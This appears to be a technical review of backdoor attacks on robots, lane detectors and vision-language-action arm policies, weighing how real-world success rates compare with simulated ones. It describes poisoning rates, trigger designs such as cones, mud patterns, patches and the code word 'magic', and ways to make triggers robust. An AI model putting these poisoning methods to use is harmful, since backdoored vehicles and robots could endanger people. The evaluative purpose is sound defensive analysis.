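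| Poisoned steps chosen at random | 90.2% | 51.6% |

Each change lowered ASR by at least 26 points but moved clean success by no more than about three. The three ASR losses add up to 98.8 points, more than the 83.5 that could be lost, so the parts can't contribute independently. For example, varied patches may help only if the poisoned steps change the policy enough for it to learn them.

In another test with the complete method, doubling the poisoning rate to 10% raised ASR to 88.7% and lowered clean success to 87.3%. Doubling the rate achieved most of the ASR gain that tripling it did, with a much smaller drop in clean success.

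All three reduced versions scored below BadRL's 57.0%, even though BadRL has no diffusion model. The version with one fixed patch broadly resembles BadRL, since both use a fixed trigger, augment it and poison selected steps, but their ASRs differ by almost 14 points. Implementation details, variation between training runs or too few trials could each produce a gap that large, so the exact ranking of the three parts deserves little weight.

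The diffusion model's training loss measures only how well it predicts the noise added to patch images. That loss doesn't include the policy's response or the robot's motion, so the model can't learn from them which patches work, although Huang and colleagues write that it comes to prefer patches that reliably produce the target behaviour on the robot. Instead, the policy learns to respond to whatever patches the model produces. A simpler source of varied patches might work just as well. The ablation doesn't test this, because it compares the model with a single fixed patch.

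### Whether the augmentation imitated distance

The main text lists random changes of scale, viewpoint, rotation, brightness, contrast and colour, along with partial occlusion. The appendix of the revised version leaves out the changes of viewpoint, rotation and colour, and its scale change resizes the patch and then returns it to its original size. This step may blur the patch, but the patch still covers 16 by 16 pixels. If training followed the appendix, the training images never showed the patch nearer or farther away.

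The real patch looks very different to the camera as the robot approaches. The paper doesn't give the patch's printed size, so this example assumes a 20 cm square and a level camera 15 cm above the floor with a 60-degree field of view. At a distance of about 90 cm, the patch appears 16 pixels wide, as in training, but less than 4 pixels tall, because the camera sees the floor at a shallow angle. At 45 cm, it appears twice as wide. At top speed, the robot covers the distance between these two points in about two seconds, while the patch moves down the image.

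If these assumptions are roughly right, the policy trained on an upright square and then responded to a flat strip that kept growing. It may have learned a broad feature shared by both, such as unusual colours low in the image. If so, a mat or a sheet of paper on the floor might also activate the backdoor. Alternatively, the camera could have pointed downwards, or the attackers could have printed a longer patch to correct for the angle. The printed size and the camera's height and tilt would show which explanation is right, and a harmless patch with a different pattern would test how specific the trigger is.

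It also isn't clear which augmentations were left out of training to get the 56.7% attack success rate (ASR). If the code followed the appendix, the 27-point drop from 83.5% came mainly from removing changes in sharpness and brightness, and training with real variation in size and angle might raise ASR above 83.5%. If the code followed the main text, the 83.5% result already includes training with that variation.

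### Two explanations for the older attacks' low scores

In the first version, Huang and colleagues argue that simulated attacks assume the robot executes every command, but that a real control stack weakens the backdoor by suppressing abrupt or unsafe commands.

The control stack surely has some effect, but it can't easily explain the differences between attacks, because every attack ran through the same one. The stack handles two policies identically if they send the same series of commands, so the 62-point gap between DGBA and SleeperNets must begin with the policies sending different commands. Smoothing could widen such a gap if one policy responds to the patch in nearly every image and the other only now and then, but the original cause would still be the weaker policy's failure to recognize the patch consistently.

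Two other details count against the explanation. The pictures of the real robot include a run in which the triggered policy drives straight ahead and hits the obstacle, so collision avoidance failed to stop at least that attack. DGBA's training also had no obvious way to adapt to the control stack. The paper's first version defines the training penalty using the motion after the stack filters it, but also says that the simulation lacks this filtering and that the attacker has no access to the stack.

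A proper test would compare the policy's raw commands with the robot's motion, or repeat some runs with the limits relaxed in a safe area. The first version reports neither. The paper also gives only one ASR per attack, and separate ASRs for the four target behaviours would help. If the control stack were the main problem, the command to stop should get through far more often than the command to drive at an obstacle.

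According to the revised version, the problem comes from the sensors that the attacker doesn't control. The policy combines the camera image with laser readings that a flat patch doesn't change, so a patch that works with one set of readings may fail with another. Training on varied patches is supposed to make the policy respond reliably whatever the laser scanner measures.

This is more plausible, since it concerns the policy's input and can therefore differ between attacks. The revision supports it with an inequality about variance, but states the inequality without proving it. The general claim does need a proof, because it isn't true of every policy. Suppose a policy calculates its turn rate as

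turn rate = f(image) + g(laser readings)

If a network processes the patch and the laser readings separately and adds the results, the turn rate is f(patch) + g(laser readings). When the two inputs vary independently, the variance of the turn rate is the variance of f plus the variance of g. Training on many patches can reduce the variance of f but has no effect on g. Varied patches can therefore compensate for varying laser readings only if the network mixes the two inputs in a suitable way. The TurtleBot3's network mixes them in its later layers, so the effect is possible, but its size is unknown.

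Laser readings also vary in the simulator, and the older attacks trained with that variation, so their policies had as much opportunity as DGBA's to learn to ignore the readings, unless real readings differ from simulated ones in some important way. An evaluator could test whether the readings caused the failures by recording images and laser readings from failed runs, then feeding the policy the same images with other readings. If the target action appears, the original readings were preventing it; otherwise, the patch's appearance probably was.

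The simplest explanation so far is that DGBA's policies saw more varied triggers in training, so they recognized the printed one more often. The ablations support this, because using a fixed patch and removing augmentation each lowered ASR while the robot, its sensors and its control stack stayed the same. This explanation also matches the earlier results from photographs of printed triggers.

### From 100% in simulation to 21.3% on a robot

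SleeperNets seems to do almost 80 percentage points worse on the TurtleBot3 than on Atari. The two tests differ in nearly every way, and tests of the same attack in intermediate settings show that the physical world needn't be the main reason for the drop.

| Test of SleeperNets | Commands | Trigger | What ASR counts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout and Q*bert, two Atari games | Chosen from a short list | Checkerboard in each image | Single observations | 100% |
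| Hopper and two other simulated bodies | Continuous | Extra number added to the input | Single states | 0% to 7.5% |
| Intersection, simulated | Continuous | Plus sign in a depth image | Single states | 99.8% |
| TurtleBot3 with PPO, real | Continuous | Printed patch on the floor | Whole runs | 21.3% |

On Hopper and the two other simulated bodies, the adapted attack failed almost completely even in simulation, without any camera, printer or control stack. The likely reason is the change to continuous commands, which require a policy to come close to a target value instead of picking an item from a list. But the attack nearly always succeeded at the simulated intersection, which also used continuous commands, so the result evidently depends heavily on the task. Rathbun and colleagues adapted the attack themselves for the two middle rows, and Huang and colleagues may have adapted it differently.

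Huang and colleagues report no simulated ASR for their own policies, so the 21.3% may not reflect any loss in transfer.

The attacks also ranked differently on the real robot. In all six simulated environments in the SleeperNets paper, SleeperNets had the highest attack success rate, followed by TrojDRL and then BadRL. On the TurtleBot3 with PPO, the order was reversed. The versions may not have been identical, since Rathbun, Amato and Oprea gave BadRL a handmade trigger and didn't let TrojDRL alter the policy's actions during training. Still, an evaluator who can test only one or two attacks on hardware shouldn't choose them by their simulator scores.

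### Which result came first, and which one applies

In the abstract, which ICLR 2026 also published, Rathbun and colleagues claim that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first reinforcement learning backdoor to transfer to real robotic hardware. In the introduction, they claim the first backdoor of any kind to work on a robot. That broader claim is wrong if an unmanned ground vehicle counts as a robot, because Han and colleagues used a backdoored lane detector to make one turn the wrong way in 2022.

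Huang and colleagues call the effect of real deployment on such backdoors "previously overlooked" and write that existing attacks on reinforcement learning had been tested only in simulation. They don't cite Daze. Their claim is that backdoors lose effectiveness on a robot, which Rathbun and colleagues didn't measure, so the two papers overlap less than their wording suggests.

Daze and DGBA don't replicate each other either. Daze used depth cameras, hanging foam and an attacker who controls only the simulator, while DGBA used a colour camera with a laser scanner, a patch on the floor and an attacker who also changes the training updates. DGBA's 83.5% on the TurtleBot3 is still the nearest available hardware figure for a policy trained in an untrusted simulator, but it was obtained with a more powerful attacker than one who controls only the simulator. Daze uses the weaker attacker but reports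 no success rate on hardware. An evaluator of such a policy should treat a working backdoor as a realistic possibility and its success rate as unknown until someone measures it on the robot in question.

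## Poisoned road datasets tested on real roads and vehicles

Unlike Daze and DGBA, attacks on lane detectors don't have to transfer from a simulator to the real world, but their triggers still have to work as real objects. A controller steers the car towards the midpoint between the lane boundaries that the detector marks. If the detector marks them too far to the left, the car steers left.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) shows this effect on a real car without using a backdoor. The attackers cast bright shapes into a shadow on the road. The detector mistook the shapes for lane markings, and a car steered by a Comma 3X, an add-on driver-assistance device, left its lane.

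### Two cones on a campus road

Han, Xu and colleagues (2022) first presented their two-cone attack in *Clean-Annotation Backdoor Attack against Lane Detection Systems in the Wild* and later revised the paper as *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*. The trigger is a pair of cones placed close together, one upright and one fallen, in the adjacent lane near the boundary. Cones are common on roads, but this arrangement should be rare. The researchers found no example of it in common road datasets, including TuSimple, a public set of highway images. A test with one cone, or with two upright ones, would show whether the detectors learned the combination.

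Han and colleagues report a success rate of about 96% on a public dataset with less than 3% of the training images poisoned. In the first version of the paper, an image counts as a success if the accuracy of any one lane boundary falls by at least a set fraction, whichever way the boundary moves. The figure is therefore closer to a disruption rate than to an attack success rate (ASR), and they don't state which fraction they used. In the appendix of the revised version, they calculate ASR over all the boundaries in an image and describe the results as "very low". They attribute this to the measure, because the cones affect only the lane the car is in.

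When trained with 100 poisoned images, a detector called SCNN placed 92.6% of lane points correctly on clean images and 71.0% on images with the cones. With only 20 poisoned images, about 0.6% of the training set, its accuracy on images with the cones was 87.0%. Twenty poisoned images had a larger effect on another detector, LaneATT, lowering its accuracy with the cones to 76.5%. Using 100 lowered it only slightly further, to 75.8%.

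The researchers drove an unmanned ground vehicle with a colour-and-depth camera on a straight campus road and a right-hand bend. On the straight road, they compared an unpoisoned detector with detectors trained on 20 to 100 poisoned images, and the lane error grew with the number of poisoned images. This is good evidence of a working backdoor, because if the trigger cones had merely confused the detectors, they should have affected all the detectors similarly.

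The vehicle that turned left and hit the trees ran a model poisoned by a different version of the attack, in which the poisoned images look harmless and correctly labelled until the training software shrinks them. On stored images, this version lowered SCNN's accuracy only from 88.3% to 80.6% when the cones were meant to make a right-hand bend look like a left-hand one. Point accuracy is a poor guide to where a vehicle will go, because the false lane begins beyond the cones and most of the points nearer the car stay correct.

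At the bend, the researchers put the cones 7 m ahead of the vehicle, which they give as the safe braking distance at 25 mph, not a measured test speed. The attack also worked at shorter distances. The revised paper adds tests on a Baidu Apollo vehicle and identifies the ground vehicle as a Weston Robot product, but it presents the road results as pictures, without speeds, number of runs or success rates. It also doesn't state whether the detectors were trained on any campus images. The first version mentions a "huge gap" between the dataset and the campus, which suggests they weren't. The tests show that real cones can activate a backdoor planted through edited images, but not how reliably.

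### A trigger without a fixed shape

BadLANE is a 2024 attack by Zhang and colleagues, who are not the group that tested the FANUC arm. They doubt that fixed triggers work from a moving car, and tests of a backdoored object detector in *Detector Collapse* (2024) support them. The attack became unreliable with a fixed-pattern trigger when the researchers varied the camera's distance from 1 to 5 m and its angle from 15 to 165 degrees, while a real basketball worked better as the trigger.

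BadLANE's trigger imitates mud with 900 brown pixels scattered over a 100-by-100-pixel square, which can lie anywhere in a 1,280-by-720 road image. A second network produces versions of the trigger with the effects of sun, shadow, rain and snow. In the main comparison, the attackers tried to make the detector draw every lane 60 pixels to one side of its true position. They measured attack success rate (ASR) as the share of lane points that fell within 20 pixels of these false lanes.

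The table shows LaneATT's scores with 10% of the training images poisoned. All the changes to the test images, including the weather effects, were digital.

| Change to the test images | Cones | BadLANE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 94.4% |
| Trigger size | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Trigger shape | 85.1% | 94.4% |
| Rain | 78.6% | 93.8% |
| Viewpoint | 64.1% | 94.4% |
| Snow | 60.3% | 92.4% |
| Trigger position | 55.3% | 86.5% |
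| Shadow | 52.4% | 94.1% |
| Sunlight | 51.4% | 92.0% |

A score near 53% probably means that the trigger had no effect. The simplest attack, a white square in the corner of the image, scored between 52.6% and 52.9% on a detector called PolyLaneNet in every condition, including the unchanged one. The score may include credit for image rows where neither the true lane nor the false one has a point. If so, the cones failed completely in sunlight. Their low score when moved is partly intended, since Han and colleagues wanted the backdoor to respond only to cones in one place.

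The paper's headline result is an average gain of 25.15 percentage points in ASR over three older attacks. It is the mean of the gains for four kinds of false lane, which differ enormously:

| What the attacker wants the detector to do | Cones | BadLANE | Gain over all three older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss every lane | 40.5% | 94.6% | 61.2 points |
| Shift the lanes sideways | 70.3% | 90.7% | 24.5 points |
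| Rotate the lanes | 76.5% | 86.5% | 14.5 points |
| Straighten the lanes | 92.2% | 92.4% | 0.5 points |

The percentages are averages over four detectors and all nine conditions. Straightened lanes often lie close to the true ones, so even the white square scored about 92%. An evaluator should use the row for the relevant attack rather than the headline figure, and check what score the same images get without a trigger.

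Zhang and colleagues also tested how much each part of the method contributed. When they removed the network that adds weather effects, LaneATT's average ASR under changed light and weather fell from 93.1% to 83.1%, but its average under changed position, shape, viewpoint and size barely changed. When they also replaced the scattered pixels with a fixed brown square, the average under changed position, shape, viewpoint and size fell from 92.3% to 71.3%. Each kind of variation in training therefore made the trigger more robust mainly to the same kind of change in testing.

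### A small car that steers itself

For the physical test, Zhang and colleagues put a backdoored LaneATT detector on a JetBot, a small open-source robot car. It steered itself along a straight section of an indoor model road at 1 km/h. They put stickers with mud patterns on the road or dirtied up to a tenth of the camera lens, and counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane. With 20 runs for each combination, their percentages correspond to these counts:

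| Camera and light | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers on the road | Dirt on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera, about 100 lux | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Camera tilted 30° down, about 100 lux | 1 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Level camera, about 1,000 lux | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

In total, the car left its lane in 4 of 60 clean runs, 55 of 60 with stickers and 49 of 60 with a dirty lens. Chance can't explain the gap between the clean runs and the other two groups. The effects of camera angle and light are much less certain. The 95% Wilson intervals for 19 and 15 successes in 20 runs overlap, at 76% to 99% and 53% to 89% respectively.

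Leaving the lane for any reason counts as a success, so these figures are disruption rates. Subtracting the clean rate leaves 85 percentage points for the stickers and 75 for the dirty lens. The backdoor may not have caused all of that disruption. Each sticker was the size of an A4 sheet, which covers far more of a model road than of a real one, and dirt on the lens could interfere with any detector. The paper reports no tests of an unpoisoned detector with the same stickers and dirt.

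The low speed also largely removes motion blur, one of the main difficulties of real driving. During an exposure of one fiftieth of a second, a car moves about 6 mm at 1 km/h and 28 cm at 50 km/h. The JetBot result therefore doesn't show how motion blur at road speeds would affect the trigger.

### Photographs of real cones

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack called DBALD. It places the trigger where the detector's output is most sensitive to changes in the image, then uses a diffusion model to paint in a cone or some mud that matches the surroundings. Liao and colleagues photographed two kinds of real cone at four closed-road sites, by day and by night, and ran 100 of the photographs through a poisoned LaneATT detector. They again aimed to shift the detected lanes sideways.

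| Test of LaneATT with cones | ASR |
|---|---|
| Stored images, normal conditions | 74.2% |
| Stored images, night | 70.1% |
| Photographs of real cones, day and night | 57% |
| The photographs with rain added by software | 45% |
| The photographs with blur added by software | 48% |
| The photographs with occlusion added by software | 49% |

The attack success rate was 13 to 17 points lower with real cones than with digital ones. Liao and colleagues expected a loss because they hadn't retrained the detector on the physical scenes. Rain reduced the remaining success rate by about a fifth, though they call the further losses from rain, blur and occlusion slight.

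The trigger may not account for the whole difference between 74.2% and 57%. In the main experiment, LaneATT placed 74.2% of lane points correctly on clean images, almost exactly the same as the ASR on stored images. The detector therefore followed the attacker's false lanes about as accurately as it followed true ones, and could hardly have done better. If it was also less accurate on clean images of the unfamiliar roads, the trigger may have lost little of its effect. Photographs of the same roads without cones would settle this, but the paper reports no results for any.

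Distance could also affect ASR. In a digital test with mud, ASR fell from 74.2% to 32.2% when Liao and colleagues reduced the trigger from 40 pixels wide to 10, the width it would appear at four times the distance. The 57% therefore depends on how far away the cones stood, which the paper doesn't report. A smaller test with 50 real samples of mud had an ASR of 62%. If each sample counts as one trial, the 95% confidence interval is 48% to 74%, which includes the 57% for cones, so these results don't show which trigger works better.

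When Liao and colleagues ran the older attacks themselves, BadLANE's large advantage disappeared. On CULane, a dataset with many city streets, the attack by Han and colleagues averaged 65.8% over four detectors and BadLANE averaged 61.1%. On TuSimple, both averaged about 84%. They were also nearly tied on unchanged images, as the first row of the LaneATT table shows. BadLANE's advantage therefore appears mainly when testers change the trigger or the conditions.

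### Ordinary mud and ordinary cones

To test what range of patterns can trigger BadLANE's backdoor, Zhang and colleagues added ten new mud patterns to road images. The patterns came from the internet and the real world, and none were in the poisoned training data. They activated the backdoor effectively, sometimes better than the artificial patterns did. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that the attack generalizes, but it also means that the backdoor would probably respond to mud that no attacker had placed. A dirty lens is a common fault, and it was enough to take the JetBot out of its lane in most runs.

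The main text reports no test with dirt not intended as a trigger, such as grey slush, dead leaves or an oil stain. The nearest measure is LaneATT's accuracy on clean images, which was 95.0% with the backdoor and 95.8% without it. This small difference is weak evidence that such dirt won't set off the backdoor, because clean images may contain hardly any mud. When Liao and colleagues searched their own clean data for harmless patterns that resembled their triggers, they found no mud-like textures and only 129 images with cone-like shapes. A developer who tests only on standard datasets would probably miss a mud backdoor, but driving past a building site after rain might expose it.

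DBALD has a similar problem because its trigger can be a single cone, which is common at roadworks. Liao and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 8.2% on TuSimple, but they obtained it by setting a threshold for how closely harmless patterns may resemble the triggers. They don't report how often the detector drew false lanes on those images, so the rate can't be used to predict how often a car would swerve at ordinary roadworks.

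The pair of cones used by Han and colleagues is specific enough to avoid much of this problem, but it must be placed carefully for the same reason. An evaluator can measure both sides of this trade-off by testing each trigger with matching harmless objects, using single cones for the pair and leaves or wet soil for the mud.

### From a false lane to a vehicle off its path

Whether a false lane takes the car out of its real one depends on the controller, the speed and how long the trigger stays in view. The 60-pixel shift that BadLANE and DBALD both used is an example. On the road, it corresponds to

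sideways shift = pixel shift × distance ahead / focal length in pixels

With an assumed focal length of 1,000 pixels, 60 pixels equal 0.6 m at 10 m ahead and 1.2 m at 20 m. If the false lane persists, a controller that steers toward the midpoint 10 m ahead will settle about 0.6 m from the true centre, and one that steers toward the midpoint 20 m ahead will settle about 1.2 m from it. A car 1.8 m wide in a lane 3.5 m wide has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so only the second controller takes the car over the line, although the detector's ASR is the same in both cases.

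The car also needs time to get there. If the detector responds to cones 5 to 30 m ahead, a car at 50 km/h crosses that range in 1.8 seconds. Turning may also end the cones' effect early and let the controller steer back to the centre. Patches of mud along a road could keep the false lane in place for longer.

A road test is closed-loop only if the network's output controls the vehicle, so that each error changes what the camera records next. *FIGhost* (2025), a backdoor attack on traffic-sign recognition, uses a trigger of fluorescent ink that an ultraviolet lamp makes visible. It was tested on a closed road with a human driver, so the tests included real light and motion, but a wrong sign label had no effect on the car. The paper acknowledges that it evaluates the recognition component rather than the whole vehicle, and that the attack may fail when the lamp is more than 20 m from the sign.

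*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compares ordinary driving networks in closed-loop tests in a simulator and on a Donkey Car, a small self-driving model car, by their steering angles and distance from the lane centre. With the same measurements, a tester could distinguish a car that drifts 10 cm when it passes the trigger from one that drives straight off the road. A count of lane departures would record the 10 cm drift as a failed attack, without showing how close it came to succeeding.

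Of the lane-detection tests, the JetBot runs are the best controlled for judging danger on a road, because the car steered itself and the clean runs provide a baseline. Their weakness is their scale and speed. The ground vehicle's crash is closer to real driving, but no crash rate is given. DBALD's 57% comes from real roads, but it does not mean that a car would have a 57% chance of leaving its lane.

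### Driving policies without a separate lane detector

An end-to-end driving policy maps camera images directly to steering or a planned path. It may not depend on lane markings the way a lane detector does, so test results for a lane detector don't establish how the policy would behave. A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no hardware test of a backdoored end-to-end driving policy, but it didn't cover news reports or company publications.

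The closest backdoor studies did not test on a real vehicle. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) tests its attack in simulation, using a particular pattern of movement by several nearby cars as the trigger. Like the motionless opponent in *BACKDOORL*, this trigger can occur by accident. Similar harmless manoeuvres also activated the backdoor until the attackers added counterexamples to the training data, and real traffic would contain many more such manoeuvres.

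*BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a video world model, a network that predicts how the scene ahead will develop. When the trigger is present, the network predicts a clear road, and the car's path planner takes no evasive action. The attackers poison the video but not the recorded driving actions. The tests use recorded clips, so the planned path never changes the next image.

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports 120 hardware runs, in batches of 20, using JetBots and a visual trigger beside the lane. But program code controls the JetBots, so the runs don't test whether a learned driving policy responds to a trigger.

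Closed-loop hardware tests of end-to-end policies are feasible. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked such policies without a backdoor, using a car in front that displayed misleading images on a rear screen. They diverted the victim car to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes and also tested the attack on a physical Donkey Car. Their system monitored the victim's response and changed the image when the car didn't turn enough, which a printed patch or a cone can't do. Their success rate therefore can't be used to estimate how well a backdoor with a fixed trigger would work, but the same small car could be used to test a poisoned policy with the trigger, without it, and with a harmless object in its place.

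## Robot arms trained on poisoned demonstrations

Several research groups have run backdoored end-to-end policies on real robot arms, where triggers usually transfer from training more easily than on vehicles. The arm, camera and table can be the same in training and testing, as in the FANUC experiment, so the trigger may look almost identical in both.

A fixed camera also keeps the trigger's apparent size within a narrow range. By the pinhole formula, a cup 8 cm wide seen from 1 m away is about 44 pixels wide in a 640-pixel-wide image with a 60-degree field of view. Moving the cup 30 cm nearer or farther changes this to 63 or 34 pixels, whereas driving from 3 m to 1 m tripled the width of the patch in the wheeled robot's image. A camera on the arm's wrist lacks this advantage because it moves with the arm.

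The demonstrations can also be recorded with the same motors and controller that the trained robot uses. If a person has already steered the arm through the attacker's motion, the arm can evidently perform it. An attacker who edits a recorded motion has to check that the arm can perform the edited version. Zhang and colleagues kept their edited motions within the FANUC arm's physical limits.

### Where the poisoned demonstrations came from

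The size of this advantage depends on how the attackers made the poisoned demonstrations. They can place the trigger on the table and record the arm performing the wrong motion, so that images and motion match. If they instead edit an ordinary recording, the trigger may have to carry over from an edited image to a real object, as the traffic cones did. It is often unclear from the papers which method the attackers used on the real arm.

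| Study and arm | Poisoned demonstrations for the real arm | Trigger on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, FANUC and xArm 6 | Clean demonstrations with a trigger added and part of the motion changed; unclear whether the trigger was on the table or in edited images | Common workshop objects |
| *AttackVLA*, Franka | 4% of a dataset collected by hand on the real arm; unclear how the cube entered the images | Blue cube plus a code word in the instruction |
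| *FlowHijack*, Franka | Based on ten human-steered demonstrations per task; unclear how the triggers entered the images | Everyday objects, such as a covered cup or a white bag |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, AgileX PiPER | Two per task, alongside 200 clean ones; recording method not given | An extra blue cup |

If Zhang and colleagues only edited existing recordings, the images after the edited drop would still show the gripper holding the part. This would matter for the FANUC and xArm results because, after a drop on the real arm, the policy would receive images of an empty gripper, which its poisoned examples never showed. If they recorded the demonstrations again, there would be no such mismatch.

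None of these studies trained a backdoored policy in a simulator and then ran it unchanged on a real arm. The three that report simulated results trained separate policies for the real arm, with different tasks and usually different triggers, so the difference between their simulated and real rates does not measure transfer.

One attack in *AttackVLA* did come straight from simulation, but it was a patch designed to confuse an unpoisoned model, not a backdoor. The researchers printed the patch and placed it in the real scene, and the arm failed in 42.5% of runs. A backdoored version of the same type of model also failed in 40% of its clean runs, so the printed patch may have had hardly any effect.

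A video of an arm performing the attacker's motion is evidence only if a poisoned policy controlled the arm. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) includes a demonstration on a DOFBOT Pro, a low-cost arm, but the researchers scripted the motions and specified the trigger by hand. They left tests of the poisoned policy on the arm to future work.

### TrojanRobot and a compromised perception module

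TrojanRobot, an earlier attack from 2024, uses no poisoned demonstrations. In *Robot Collapse*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe it as an attack on a robot whose software has separate parts. A language model divides the user's instruction into steps, a vision model locates the objects, and ready-made routines move the arm. The attackers insert an extra model. When this model detects the trigger, it changes the names of the objects to look for. The arm may then, for example, handle two objects in the wrong order.

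In the basic version, the extra model learned the trigger, a yellow CD, from 270 phone photographs. Three later versions used a large ready-made model with hidden instructions that described the trigger in words. Wang and colleagues tested all four on a UR3e arm with 18 everyday instructions.

| Version | Average simulated ASR | Average ASR on the UR3e |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 58% | 17% |
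| Swapping the order of objects | 86% | 35% |
| Leaving objects where they are | 86% | 56% |
| Handling an object the attacker chose | 90% | 44% |

Even without an attack, the real arm succeeded only 59% of the time, compared with 82% in simulation. The simulated tests also used different robot software, so the table doesn't show how much of the drop in ASR came from the physical trigger. Describing a trigger in words avoids the need for matching training images, but it can make the trigger too broad. GPT-4o, one of the large models tested, mistook a blue bin and a blue umbrella for the trigger, a blue block.

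### Dropping a part or missing a grasp

The highest real ASRs come from attacks that need only one wrong motion. Zhang and colleagues call their study preliminary, and it had ten runs per condition. Besides sorting screws, the arms collected items from a table and placed them on a tray by colour. The attack on this boxing task made the arm drop a blue roll of solder wire while lifting it. Five poisoned demonstrations were enough for these results:

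| Arm and task | Clean success | Attacker's drop with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, boxing | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm 6, sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm 6, boxing | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The arms dropped the part in 36 of 40 triggered runs and completed the proper task in 37 of 40 clean ones. The backdoor worked on two makes of arm, so a peculiarity of the FANUC's controller is unlikely to explain it. The triggers appeared near the edge of the overhead camera's image, where the arm was less likely to cover them.

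Zhang and colleagues report no runs of an unpoisoned policy with the trigger objects present, but a test of their proposed defence partly makes up for this. Their software looked for suspicious areas away from the task and removed them from the image before it reached the policy. The trigger object stayed on the table, but the drop occurred in only one of five runs, and the arm completed the proper task in all five. The counts add up to six, so either the arm recovered from a drop in one run or the counts come from separate runs. Either way, the test suggests that the image of the object caused the drops.

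The main attack in *FlowHijack* also needs only one small error, making the gripper close beside the object instead of on it. It targets π0, a VLA model that generates each motion by refining random numbers in small steps. The backdoor shifts the early steps, which set the general direction, and leaves the later ones to smooth the motion. The attackers have to change the training objective as well as the data, so someone who can only supply demonstrations couldn't use this attack.

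In simulation, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged about 82% when the trigger was the state of an object, such as an upside-down cup, and 89% when it was something in the background. These figures count every failed task, so they measure disruption. The same policies failed in about 6% and 8% of clean runs, so failure rates were about 76 and 81 percentage points higher with the trigger.

The researchers tested the Franka arm on five desktop tasks and five kitchen tasks, and they describe two failures in detail. The gripper stopped short of an ink bottle when a white bag was in the background, and it closed on empty air beside a bowl when a nearby cup had its lid on. They report that the arm "consistently" failed when a trigger was present, but they give no attack success rate for the real arm and no number of runs. The pictures show that the attack can work with ordinary objects, but not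 how often it does.

Some of these triggers, such as an open drawer, a covered cup or a person wearing a watch, would also be hard to keep out of a normal workplace. In simulation, a policy triggered by an upside-down cup failed in only about 10% of runs when the cup was upright or on its side. That specificity doesn't prevent accidental activation if the trigger state is common, as a covered cup is in a kitchen.

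### A wrong task from start to finish

BackdoorVLA, the attack introduced in *AttackVLA*, has the more demanding goal of making the arm complete a whole task chosen by the attacker. On the Franka arm, the correct task was to put a blue cup on a plate. The attackers trained one model to put fried chicken in a rubbish bin instead, and another to put the chicken on the plate. Both models used π0-fast, a variant of π0. The average attack success rate was 50%.

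The real rate was lower than the simulated average over three VLA models, which was 58.4%, but about the same as the simulated average for π0-fast alone, which was 48.2%, or 43% according to the paper's introduction. The paper describes its real results as lower than the simulated ones, which is true only of the first comparison. The close match with π0-fast's simulated average may be a coincidence, because the simulated tests used other tasks and a popcorn container in place of the blue cube.

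The 50% also doesn't measure the attack success rate (ASR) of the blue cube alone, because the instruction contained the code word "magic". A word in the instruction reaches the policy exactly as it did in training, whatever the light or viewpoint. In simulation with π0-fast, the word alone gave an average ASR of 55.0%, the object alone 41.5% and the two together 48.2%. With OpenVLA on one group of tasks, the word alone worked in every run and the object alone in 5.3% of runs. *AttackVLA* reports no real runs of BackdoorVLA with only the cube or only the word, so the word may have caused most of the successes on the arm.

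The real-arm test in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* left the instruction unchanged, so only the scene could set off the attack. A single policy based on π0.5, a successor to π0, controlled a six-jointed PiPER arm using images from one colour camera. The researchers poisoned about 1% of the demonstrations, two for each of four tasks, and added a blue cup to the triggered scenes. The attack counted as a success only if the arm put the cup stably on a white plate without grasping any object from its proper task.

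The table compares the real-robot results, from 20 runs per task and condition, with those for π0.5 in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. "Target" is the attacker's task, and the "disrupted" columns give the disruption rate.

| Proper task on the real arm | Clean success: simulated | Clean success: real | Target: simulated | Target: real | Disrupted: simulated | Disrupted: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
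| Blue bowl on plate | 94.8% | 14 of 20 | 82.4% | 12 of 20 | 91.4% | 16 of 20 |
| Toy apple in bowl | 95.6% | 14 of 20 | 86.8% | 8 of 20 | 88.4% | 20 of 20 |
| Yellow cup in tray | 93.2% | 14 of 20 | 80.4% | 12 of 20 | 87.2% | 18 of 20 |
| Two-step task with apple, bowl and tray | 89.2% | 6 of 20 | 71.4% | 14 of 20 | 89.4% | 18 of 20 |
| All tasks | 93.2% | 48 of 80 (60%) | 80.3% | 46 of 80 (57.5%) | 89.1% | 72 of 80 (90%) |

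The target success rate was about 23 points lower on the real arm than in simulation, but the clean success rate was 33 points lower. The real arm was therefore worse at moving objects in general, which could explain the lower target rate without a weaker response to the trigger. The poisoning itself did little to lower the clean success rate, since an unpoisoned policy completed 50 of 80 clean runs.

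The triggered runs allow a rough estimate of how often the policy missed the trigger. The arm completed its proper task in 8 of the 80 runs. If the policy succeeded at its usual 60% rate whenever it ignored the cup, it ignored the cup in about 13 runs. It would then have responded to the cup in the other 67 and finished the attacker's task in 46 of them, or about 69%. The apple task fits this estimate, since the arm failed at the proper task in every triggered run but moved the cup to the plate in only 8 of 20.

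This estimate assumes that the cup had no effect of its own. In simulation, an unpoisoned π0.5 failed in 5.9% of runs with the trigger object present, compared with 3.1% in published tests without it. The paper reports no such runs on the real arm, where a blue cup could be easier to confuse with the blue bowl or the yellow cup.

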